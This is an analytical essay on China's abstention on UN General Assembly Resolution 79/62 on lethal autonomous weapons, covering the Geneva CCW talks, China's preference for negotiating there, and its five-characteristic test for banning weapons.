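# China's abstention on UN General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons

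## What Resolution 79/62 says and how states voted

On 2 December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, including China's. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban some of them, regulate them, or rely on the existing law of war.

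China abstained even though it does not present itself as an opponent of new rules. *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published eleven days before the first vote on the draft, called it necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when conditions are ripe". The United States voted for the resolution, though according to Human Rights Watch (2024) it had fought hard to keep any mandate for treaty negotiations out of the text.

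### The weapons and the forums

An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to choose what to hit and when, a choice a soldier would otherwise make. Some have existed for years, as Human Rights Watch points out, but their users have limited them to certain types of target, short periods and small areas. Advances in artificial intelligence are loosening those limits. States had not agreed on a definition of LAWS when the Assembly voted. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines them. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

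Those countries are the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties, who meet in Geneva, took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years, and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS in 2016. The group's task, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group does not negotiate treaties itself, but the elements could end up in a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration.

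The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop a result that all the others accept. The most recent case came in November 2026, when the parties met to settle what should follow the expert group's work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The 128 parties settled for more talks until 2028, under a decision that does not mention a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the lack of results in Geneva and names India, Israel, Russia and the United States, but not China, as the states that have used it most. The organisation co-founded the campaign for a treaty and would like the talks to move elsewhere, so it has a motive to stress the rule's drawbacks.

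In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, none has a veto, and a majority is enough to adopt a resolution. Disarmament drafts go first to the First Committee, which includes all 193 states, and the full Assembly then votes on those the Committee approves. Each government could therefore take a position on the LAWS text twice, about four weeks apart.

### What the Assembly agreed to

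Resolution 79/62 was the Assembly's second on the subject. In the first, Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to gather views on LAWS from governments and others. More than 73 countries, the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society groups contributed to the report he released in August 2024. Austria's representative told the First Committee that the new draft built on the 2023 text and responded to that report, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

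Austria submitted the draft on 17 October 2024 with fifteen other states: five from Europe (Switzerland, Ireland, Belgium, Malta and Liechtenstein), five from Latin America and the Caribbean (Mexico, Brazil, Guatemala, Costa Rica, and Trinidad and Tobago), and New Zealand, Kiribati, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Twelve more states, including Norway, Croatia and Ecuador, became sponsors later. No permanent member of the Security Council sponsored it.

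The official text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has a preamble and twelve operative paragraphs. In the first two operative paragraphs, the Assembly welcomes the Secretary-General's report and notes a broadly shared view that states should deal with these weapons "with utmost urgency", in particular through the expert group in Geneva.

Paragraphs 3 to 5 deal only with the CCW talks in Geneva. The Assembly says the problem falls within the purposes of the CCW and encourages every member state to join the convention and take part in the expert group, if only as an observer. It calls on the group to complete its mandate "as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025", and asks the CCW's parties to spare no effort to that end and to take the Secretary-General's report into account. The Assembly was pressing the group to move quickly. The parties had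 given the group its mandate in 2023, and it took three years; its chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Even if the group had finished early, it would have produced only a list of elements, and the CCW's parties would still have had to decide, again by consensus, to open negotiations.

After a general paragraph on the need for a "comprehensive and inclusive approach", the Assembly sets up two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025 to consider the Secretary-General's report (paragraphs 7 to 11). All member and observer states may participate fully, as may international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Secretary-General is to provide support, and the chair of the expert group is invited to brief the meeting. The consultations should if possible follow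 a session of the expert group, so that they can enrich its discussions. In paragraph 12 the Assembly puts LAWS on the provisional agenda of its next annual session, and the First Committee voted on a third resolution in November 2025.

Under paragraph 7, the New York consultations are to take place "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate and in a manner that supports its fulfilment, but they are also open to proposals and topics that the group may not yet have discussed in detail. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives ethics and human rights as examples, and expresses the hope that states will use the talks to lay foundations for treaty negotiations. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who was a central figure in the drafting, told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that the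 expert group must move on to negotiating a binding instrument, and that supporters also needed to build momentum for regulation in other forums such as the Assembly. A government that wanted Geneva to remain the only venue could therefore object to paragraph 7, even though the New York meeting lasted only two days.

The resolution does not ban any weapons. The closest it comes to a prohibition is a line in the preamble that any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". This restates a duty states already have, since international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

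The resolution also does not open negotiations. The Secretary-General had repeatedly called for a binding treaty with a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Assembly mentions those calls only once, in the preamble, using the verb "noting", which in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval. Elsewhere in the preamble, it uses "welcoming" for the work of the expert group and "affirming" for the principle that international law applies. Twenty states still abstained when the Assembly voted separately on the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls.

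In the operative part, the Assembly uses "decides" in just three places: to hold the consultations, to set their length and openness, and to return LAWS to its agenda. It only calls on, invites or encourages the expert group and the CCW's parties, because it has no authority over them.

The sponsors had wanted more from the resolution. Stop Killer Robots attributes the cuts to "a small number of highly-militarised states", without saying which ones, and calls the result a small step forward. Kmentt regretted that the final text authorised only two days of talks and lacked a clearer focus on regulation. Both were arguing for a stronger resolution and so had reason to play this one down, but the text supports their assessment. It contains no commitment to negotiate, so such a commitment cannot explain China's abstention.

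### The two votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The Committee's report, *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists the abstainers as China, Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine.

On 2 December the full Assembly adopted the text by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and nine states not voting. The same three governments opposed it as in the Committee. All thirteen states that had abstained in the Committee did so again, joined by Fiji and Nicaragua, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Fiji had voted for the text in the Committee, where Nicaragua had not voted on the text as a whole.

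Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

At the request of Russia and Israel, states also voted on nineteen individual paragraphs before each vote on the whole resolution, and China's choices in those votes are evidence about its reasons. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists the provisions that were voted on separately. The list includes most of the paragraphs about New York but not paragraphs 3 to 5, which support the expert group.

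### What an abstention expresses

Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, only votes for and against count towards the majority, so China's abstention did not affect whether the resolution passed. China could still take part in the consultations, which were open to every member state. A Chinese vote against would have raised the number of opposing votes from 3 to 4 without blocking the resolution, whereas a Chinese objection in Geneva could have stopped a decision.

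A government that abstains can withhold support without joining the opponents, and it can object to part of a text without objecting to the rest. Russia went further, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Its delegation told the Committee that the document pursued an unacceptable goal, one it had also seen in the 2023 resolution, and voted against all six paragraphs from 7 to 12.

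India abstained on paragraphs 7 and 9 because it considered the CCW the appropriate forum and parallel processes a duplication of effort, according to its Permanent Mission to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024). It also objected that human rights law and international criminal law lay outside the First Committee's subject matter, and that the draft went beyond LAWS into contested concepts. India's single abstention on the whole text covered all of these objections, but the roll call does not show them.

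The list of abstainers gives little reason to assume a shared motive. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states abstained alongside Iran and Syria. Investment in military AI does not by itself explain the votes. Human Rights Watch observes that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained have invested heavily in it, but the United States, which has its own autonomous weapons programmes, voted in favour. Fiji abstained on several paragraphs in the Committee but voted for the draft as a whole, then abstained on the same text four weeks later.

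Governments can give their reasons in an explanation of vote, a short statement for the record. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists ten such statements on the LAWS draft. Five came from states that abstained (China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) and five from states that voted in favour (Egypt, France, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States, which spoke for a group). A vote in favour can evidently come with reservations too. China put its views on record and abstained, but a government with doubts about a second venue could also have recorded those doubts and supported the resolution.

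## China's case for keeping the talks in Geneva

China gave its reasons for abstaining in an explanation of vote on the First Committee draft, known as L.77. Reaching Critical Will lists that explanation but does not quote it, and the United Nations left it out of its summary of the 5 November meeting. China's argument therefore has to be reconstructed from its other statements around the time of the vote, made to the First Committee in October 2024 and October 2025 and to the CCW's parties in November of both years. The reconstruction probably captures China's general reasons, since the wording changes little from one statement to the next, but China's delegate may also have objected to particular paragraphs.

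### The argument, step by step

In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum to discuss this issue", and the Chinese delegation used almost the same words a year later. China did not explain at length why in either statement, but in both it said that arms control has to balance legitimate military needs against humanitarian concerns. The CCW suits that aim because no majority there can impose a rule on a state that thinks it needs the weapon. In the General Assembly, a majority that owns few autonomous weapons could write recommendations for the minority that is building them.

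The next step in China's argument, which China leaves unstated, concerns who takes part in the talks. Russia made this point for its own purposes, telling the Committee that the expert group "brings together all key States" working on the technology, according to Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brazil, which sponsored the resolution and wants a treaty, agrees with Russia on this point. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Brazil counted "the participation of all major stakeholders" among the group's "unequivocal advantages". The consensus rule helps keep those states in the talks because none of them risks being outvoted.

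China wants definitions agreed before a treaty. In 2024 it looked forward to "consensus by all parties on issues such as definition, characterization and scope". One reason to settle them first is that the definition determines which weapons a ban covers. A broad definition could include the automatic air defences that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one could leave almost every weapon untouched. A government cannot judge what it would be giving up until it knows which definition applies.

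A second forum could make it harder to agree on a definition. Russia complained that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", and warned that this could create legal uncertainty and hamper the expert group's search for a common description. If diplomats in New York discussed all autonomous weapons systems and those in Geneva discussed only lethal ones, governments could end up with two descriptions that do not match. China does not make this point in its general statements, but the point is the best available link between its concerns about definitions and about the forum.

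China would negotiate only after states agreed on what they were regulating. It set out this order most clearly in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), where it supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and added that states should first seek consensus on "the relevant working characterisations and the scope of the regulation". China had dropped the word "definition". A working characterisation is a provisional description used for discussion, so China may have relaxed its condition slightly since its earlier statement, or it may just have adopted the expert group's vocabulary.

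On this reading, China's abstention makes sense because the Assembly praised the "ongoing and valuable work" of the expert group, which China supports, but in the same resolution set up consultations in New York, which China had reason to distrust.

India's explanation of its own abstention comes closest to this argument. India said the expert group was already dealing with the full range of concerns "in a comprehensive and inclusive manner" and should now build common understandings, particularly on definitions. Russia also wants to keep the talks in Geneva but disagrees with China about their purpose. It told the Committee that international law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons, so it wants the talks to produce no new law.

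### What China did in Geneva from 2024 to 2026

The CCW's parties held their annual meeting on 13–15 November 2024, eight days after the First Committee voted on the resolution and before the full Assembly did. China told them it supported negotiating a "concise international legal instrument" based on a common understanding of what defines LAWS, according to Varella. China, India and the United Kingdom wanted the expert group to focus on characterisations and definitions in the coming year, while Mexico wanted more discussion of meaningful human control and the use of force. China was asking for a treaty in Geneva in the same month that it declined to support the resolution in New York, which counts against the idea that it talks about a treaty only in the First Committee.

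The expert group did make progress. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a "rolling text", a draft list of treaty elements, since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work this way, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The 42 countries favoured the same forum as China but disagreed with it about how much had to be settled before negotiations could begin.

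In a working paper dated 27 November 2025, two weeks after the parties' annual meeting, China (2025) called the CCW's role in humanitarian problems "irreplaceable" and supported the expert group "in continuing its discussions" so that it could make substantive progress as soon as possible. It urged the parties to use the 2026 Review Conference to "decide on the way forward". China did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS, which it had supported in the First Committee four weeks earlier, or take a position on the rolling text. The omission may mean little, since the paper covers the whole convention and devotes as much space to landmines as to LAWS. Still, if China were impatient for negotiations, it would have had good reason to mention them.

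At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the parties had the chance to open negotiations based on the group's elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

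*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It is a newsletter article from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning the parties were considering a text under which they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

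The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left the expert group to recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

China's part in this is hard to establish. Neither Løvold nor the ABC News reporter mentions it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", which could include other countries. These reports therefore give no sign that China either blocked negotiations or fought for them. Even if China stayed silent, that would prove little, because under the consensus rule, once Russia had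 objected, a government with the same doubts had no need to voice them.

The result conflicted with China's declared aims. The kind of treaty China says it wants would ban some autonomous weapons, but the words Russia had removed were the promises of bans.

### Whether a preference for Geneva explains the abstention

Many governments share China's view of the CCW, and most of them did not abstain. Varella lists fourteen states that called the convention "the" or "the most" appropriate forum at the November 2024 meeting. None of the fourteen had voted against the draft in the First Committee, and five had abstained: China, India, Israel, Poland and Türkiye. Argentina, Australia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, all on the same list, voted in favour in the full Assembly in December. A preference for Geneva may well be one of China's reasons, but it cannot explain the abstention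 on its own, since governments with the same preference supported the text.

The United States is the most telling comparison because it started from premises close to China's. In the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the US delegate called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum", opposed "the creation of a parallel process on LAWS" and thought it too early to negotiate a binding treaty. She still supported that year's resolution, because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the expert group's work. A year later the United States also voted for the text that set up the New York consultations.

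By then the text had become easier to accept for states that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva. Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, accuses France, the United Kingdom and the United States of weakening it, and complains that most nuclear-armed states helped to shrink the consultations. Acheson edits a disarmament newsletter and dislikes the outcome, but the charge fits the final text, which limits the consultations to two days and includes assurances to the expert group. If those concessions were enough for the United States, China has to explain why it still abstained.

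China could answer that a resolution's assurances do not bind the people who use the meeting. Austria's Kmentt had openly spoken of building momentum outside Geneva, and Russia told the Committee that the sponsors' real aim was a "parallel discussion track". It is reasonable to worry about where two days of talks might lead, but the 2025 New York consultations did not stop the expert group from agreeing on a final report. The failure that followed came from an objection inside the CCW.

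China's own principles also partly support the New York consultations. In 2024 it called the UN "the main channel in conventional arms control" and asked for more "synergy" among the relevant mechanisms. In 2025 it wanted to guarantee "the equal right of all countries" to take part and to strengthen the voice of developing countries. The New York consultations, open to every UN member, fit these aims better than the CCW, which has 128 parties.

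China wants to close the gap by widening the convention's membership. In its working paper, it encouraged states outside the CCW to join and pointed to its yearly donations to the convention's support unit, which help developing countries attend. Russia also notes that the expert group is open to states that have not joined. But observers have a less secure place there than in New York. At the November 2024 meeting, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the others accepted new limits on civil society. The parties lost almost all of the first of their three days and had to meet informally. Stop Killer Robots complained afterwards that states were "weaponising" the rules to keep observers out.

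### Who decides when conditions are mature

China's condition for a treaty is harder to defend than its choice of forum. China says states must first settle the characterisation of the weapons and the scope of the rules, but it sets no deadline and no test of how much agreement is enough. Under the consensus rule, every CCW party has to agree to both, including Russia, which told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument on LAWS. A government that wants no treaty can therefore prevent China's condition from being met by refusing to agree on a definition. China can then go on supporting a treaty for years without having to negotiate one. Brazil warned against this in November 2024, saying that the expert group's advantages "should not be an excuse" for "indefinite delays".

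This criticism concerns how the condition works and does not prove that China adopted it in order to delay. The events of 2026 come closer to a test of China's motive. The definition that the parties accepted in September met the first half of China's condition, at least in part, but did not address the second half. At the Review Conference, delegates were still arguing over whether an instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". China could have said in November, correctly on its own terms, that the scope remained open.

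But states usually settle a treaty's scope while negotiating it, and the 42 countries that wanted to start from an unfinished text were in effect making this argument. The CCW's consensus rule strengthens their case. A government that enters negotiations in the General Assembly without an agreed definition might be outvoted on one it dislikes. In the CCW, China could block a bad definition during negotiations as easily as before them, so it would risk little by starting early. Insisting on definitions first therefore makes good sense as protection against being outvoted in the General Assembly, but much less sense as a reason to delay negotiations in the CCW.

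China has been more eager to negotiate a treaty on outer space. At the First Committee meeting that approved the LAWS draft, its delegate called a binding instrument the "fundamental way" to secure outer space and supported an early start to negotiations, according to the United Nations. He wanted them held at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus. China's preference for such forums therefore looks like settled policy rather than an excuse invented for autonomous weapons. However, it seems to apply its demand for mature conditions more selectively. China and Russia had proposed their own draft space treaty in 2008, and a government is naturally readier to negotiate over a text it wrote.

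### A treaty without the major powers

China's best reply is that a faster process would produce a treaty without Russia, the United States and China, which would therefore bind few of the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons in large numbers. The treaty's parties might also hesitate to give up weapons that their rivals kept.

The history of landmines supports the reply to some extent. Governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Convention outside the CCW, and India has stayed out of it, citing the defensive role of mines on long borders. But India accepted the weaker rules in the CCW's amended protocol on mines. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN reports that, under that protocol, India stopped producing undetectable mines and made all its anti-personnel mines detectable. The protocol therefore changed weapons that the stricter treaty did not cover, because its rules were modest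 enough for India to accept. China is offering roughly the same bargain on autonomous weapons, with weaker rules that states unwilling to join a stricter treaty could accept.

But agreement in Geneva does not guarantee that the powers will be bound, because each CCW party decides which protocols to join. At the 2024 meeting the European Union was still urging states to accept the protocol on incendiary weapons, and the United Kingdom had only recently ratified the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. Russia or the United States could let a protocol on LAWS pass and then stay outside it. Consensus gives them a say over the wording even if they don't intend to join.

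The reply also compares a treaty without the major powers to one that includes them, but by the end of 2026 no treaty that included them existed. The Review Conference had kept Russia and the United States in the talks by accepting a mandate that did not promise binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to pursue such rules "elsewhere". If enough governments agree, China's insistence on Geneva will have helped cause the move away from Geneva that it was meant to prevent, and China will have to decide whether to join negotiations in which it has no veto.

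## How China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable

China wants states to agree on the scope of the rules before they negotiate a treaty. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, submitted to the expert group in July 2022, proposes a scope in which states would ban one class of autonomous weapons by treaty and regulate another class at home. How much the treaty would restrain states depends on which weapons fall into the banned class.

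### The 2022 working paper

China starts from the "killing chain", the sequence that runs from observing a target through orientation and decision to action. A weapon may be autonomous at some of these links and not at others. A reconnaissance drone that flies itself but plays no part in killing raises no humanitarian concern in China's view, and even autonomy within the chain does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. China concludes that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and even hinder peaceful uses of the technology. It would prohibit only "unacceptable" weapons, which have five basic characteristics:

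1. Lethality: the weapon has a payload and means sufficient to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in the task or controls it at any point while the weapon carries it out.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody has a way to stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expected.

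China's model for the ban is the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which the parties adopted in 1995, before such lasers were widely used. States that join it may not use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. They may still develop such lasers, and may keep range-finders and other military lasers that sometimes blind people by accident. The precedent suits China's purpose because it allowed states to ban an extreme weapon while keeping related technology.

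"Acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always remain under human control. China defines this to mean that armed forces can use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, that people can suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the basic principles of international humanitarian law.

China proposes no treaty rules for this class. It favours "tiered and categorized regulation", but each country would choose its own measures and how to implement them. Internationally, governments would exchange case studies and good practice and could draw up ethical norms "as a priority". China also asks governments to restrain their research, keep humans involved throughout a weapon's life cycle and train the people who build and use it, but it does not propose that anyone check whether they do.

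### From a definition to a ban

China supported the blinding-laser model before it published the five characteristics. In December 2016, according to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, it backed a binding protocol of that kind "to fill the legal gap". Its April 2018 position paper no longer mentioned such a protocol. It listed five essential features of LAWS, the same five as in 2022 and in almost the same words. A few days later, however, China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites campaigners as saying that the delegation stressed the ban would apply only to use. Under such a ban, states could have kept developing and stockpiling the weapons.

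China used the list differently in the two papers, and the change widened the subject of the talks but not the ban. In 2018 the five features defined LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS. In 2022 they defined only the class China would ban, and China added that this classification did not settle the wider definition. For example, an attack drone that its operator can switch off had no place in talks about LAWS under the 2018 paper, but under the 2022 paper it is an acceptable weapon that needs some regulation.

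### Whether a weapon must have all five characteristics

China proposes to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that China defended this condition at the expert group's July 2022 session. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the five characteristics belonged together and none could be singled out, so it saw no problem with including lethality. This reply confirms Canada's worry, because a weapon designed to injure rather than kill would escape the ban even if it had the other four characteristics.

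But China introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to". Anand and Puscas (2023) highlight this wording in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute. The wording can be read in two ways.

The five characteristics may be examples, in which case states could also ban weapons that have only some of them. Strictly speaking, China's text permits this, because it says that weapons with all five clearly pose grave risks but does not say that weapons with four are harmless. The words may instead mean that states can add characteristics to the list. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition narrows the ban.

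Based on China's answer to Canada, a weapon probably needs at least the five characteristics to count as unacceptable. The paper's open wording still matters a little, because it would let China accept a broader ban later without contradicting the paper.

### Three invented weapons

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a stretch of road for tanks. The drone recognises tanks by their shape and heat and attacks them without asking for human approval. Its software does not change in flight. An operator monitors the mission and can recall the drone until it strikes.

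The army then builds a second version without the radio link, since enemy jamming would probably cut it anyway. After launch, nobody can communicate with this drone.

A third weapon is a gun on a post that fires at anything that moves. Nobody can switch it off, and it cannot tell a soldier from a child, but it never learns anything either. Here is how the three fare under China's criteria:

| | Drone with recall | Drone without recall | Automatic gun |
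|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills indiscriminately | No | No | Yes |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| **Unacceptable** | No | No | No |
| **Acceptable** | Yes, if it can comply with humanitarian law | No | No |

The drone that can be recalled selects and attacks targets without a human decision, and most of the debate about LAWS concerns weapons that do this. China would allow it and leave the details to the government whose army uses it.

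The drone without recall belongs to neither class. It lacks two of the five characteristics, so the ban does not apply, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. This can happen because China would ban only weapons with all five characteristics, while a weapon must meet every requirement to be acceptable. China could reply that the drone is under human control because a person chose the road and the type of target. It does not say in the paper whether instructions given in advance count as control, though it invites "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy. Even if such instructions count, the drone still belongs to neither class, because nobody can stop it.

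This is a realistic possibility because jamming gives armies a reason to build weapons that work without a link to an operator. Jamming can also turn the first drone into the second in mid-flight, unless its designers programmed it to break off when it loses contact.

The automatic gun has four of the five characteristics and falls outside the ban only because it does not learn, but its inability to learn makes it no less dangerous to civilians nearby. An old-fashioned anti-personnel mine nearly fits the same description. Using the gun would still be unlawful under existing humanitarian law, but China's proposed treaty would not add to that prohibition.

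### Other two-tier proposals

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed their own two-tier approach at the same session. As Acheson reports, they wanted to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features by preserving human responsibility, ensuring appropriate human control and reducing risks.

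The seven states do not require a banned weapon to be indiscriminate, unstoppable or capable of learning, and they regulate every lethal autonomous weapon they do not ban. The drone that cannot be recalled would probably be regulated rather than banned, since a commander decides to launch it and answers for the result, so their ban is also fairly narrow. As for the automatic gun, the seven describe weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as de facto prohibited, according to Anand and Puscas.

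China is stricter than some of these governments, at least on paper, about the ability to stop a weapon. In a 2021 outline, France and Germany listed the ability to deactivate a weapon among possible measures, "unless technically not feasible". China allows no such exception for acceptable weapons.

Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and five other states went further in a draft protocol of July 2022, which would have banned weapons whose autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control. The version its supporters described to the Secretary-General in 2024, in the report published by the UN General Assembly, also contains rules on human intervention and deactivation. These rules resemble China's test for an acceptable weapon, but they would be treaty obligations, whereas China would let each government decide how to apply the test.

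### How much the ban would cover

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has drawn a "remarkably narrow line". Because a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, the category excludes many emerging weapons, including some that China is developing. These could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality, especially in cluttered or fast-changing surroundings. Mako adds that partial autonomy makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful strike. China has a duty to review the legality of new weapons but reveals very little about its reviews, and other major powers are similarly secretive. Outsiders therefore have no good way to check China's judgment that a weapon is acceptable.

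A stronger version of Mako's objection is that the treaty would ban only what is already unlawful. A weapon falls in China's banned class only if it kills regardless of its target, and humanitarian law already prohibits using such weapons. Anand and Puscas found a similar disagreement among governments in 2022. All the proposals they compared treated weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as prohibited. Some states therefore thought new law unnecessary, while others, including China, wanted it.

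China has a partial answer, because a treaty that names a type of weapon saves states from arguing over whether a particular model is inherently indiscriminate, and can also forbid them to develop or sell that type. But China does not say in the 2022 paper that its ban would extend to development, and in 2018 it had ruled out a ban on development.

China's own description of the legal problem makes its narrow ban harder to justify. In its May 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, which the UN General Assembly published, China saw "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing humanitarian law is adequate. It gave the example of whether autonomous weapons can discriminate between targets and make proportionate decisions in battle. This doubt applies to weapons that are designed to tell targets apart but may fail, like the two drones. China would ban only weapons that attack regardless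 of the target, so the weapons it is unsure about would remain outside the treaty.

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their definition is narrow. In interviews that Qiao-Franco and Bode appear to have conducted for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), delegates to the expert group said they expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, China wants to prohibit a real danger before it arrives, as states did with blinding lasers.

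This is a fair reply to the objection that the banned class is science fiction, but it does not justify the other conditions, because a lack of oversight is only one of the five characteristics a weapon must have to be banned. An advanced army that removed the operator would presumably still want its weapon to hit the enemy and spare its own troops, so the weapon would not kill indiscriminately. Its makers could also freeze the software before deployment so that it did not learn. Either feature would exempt the weapon from China's ban. The danger the delegates described is a better argument for banning weapons that operate outside human control, which is closer to what the seven European states proposed.

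Scholars differ on whether China's ambiguity is deliberate. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace it to practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy that pull China's position in different directions. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, find that ambiguity is used strategically in China's domestic debate to balance international cooperation against national security. Both explanations may be right, since officials who inherit a vague compromise can also find it useful.

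### Whether China changed the test in 2025 or 2026

There is no sign that China has revised the five characteristics. In its May 2024 submission, China referred back to them, again proposed the blinding-laser model and said it was willing to keep exploring the issue with others. Mako found that China still required all five in its contributions to the 2025 sessions, and found no new Chinese working paper in the expert group by early 2026. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's parties that November, neither repeated nor revised the list.

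The definition of LAWS has moved much further. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) records the expert group's provisional consensus on describing a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description applies even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. Both drones fit it. Unlike China's 2018 definition, it does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

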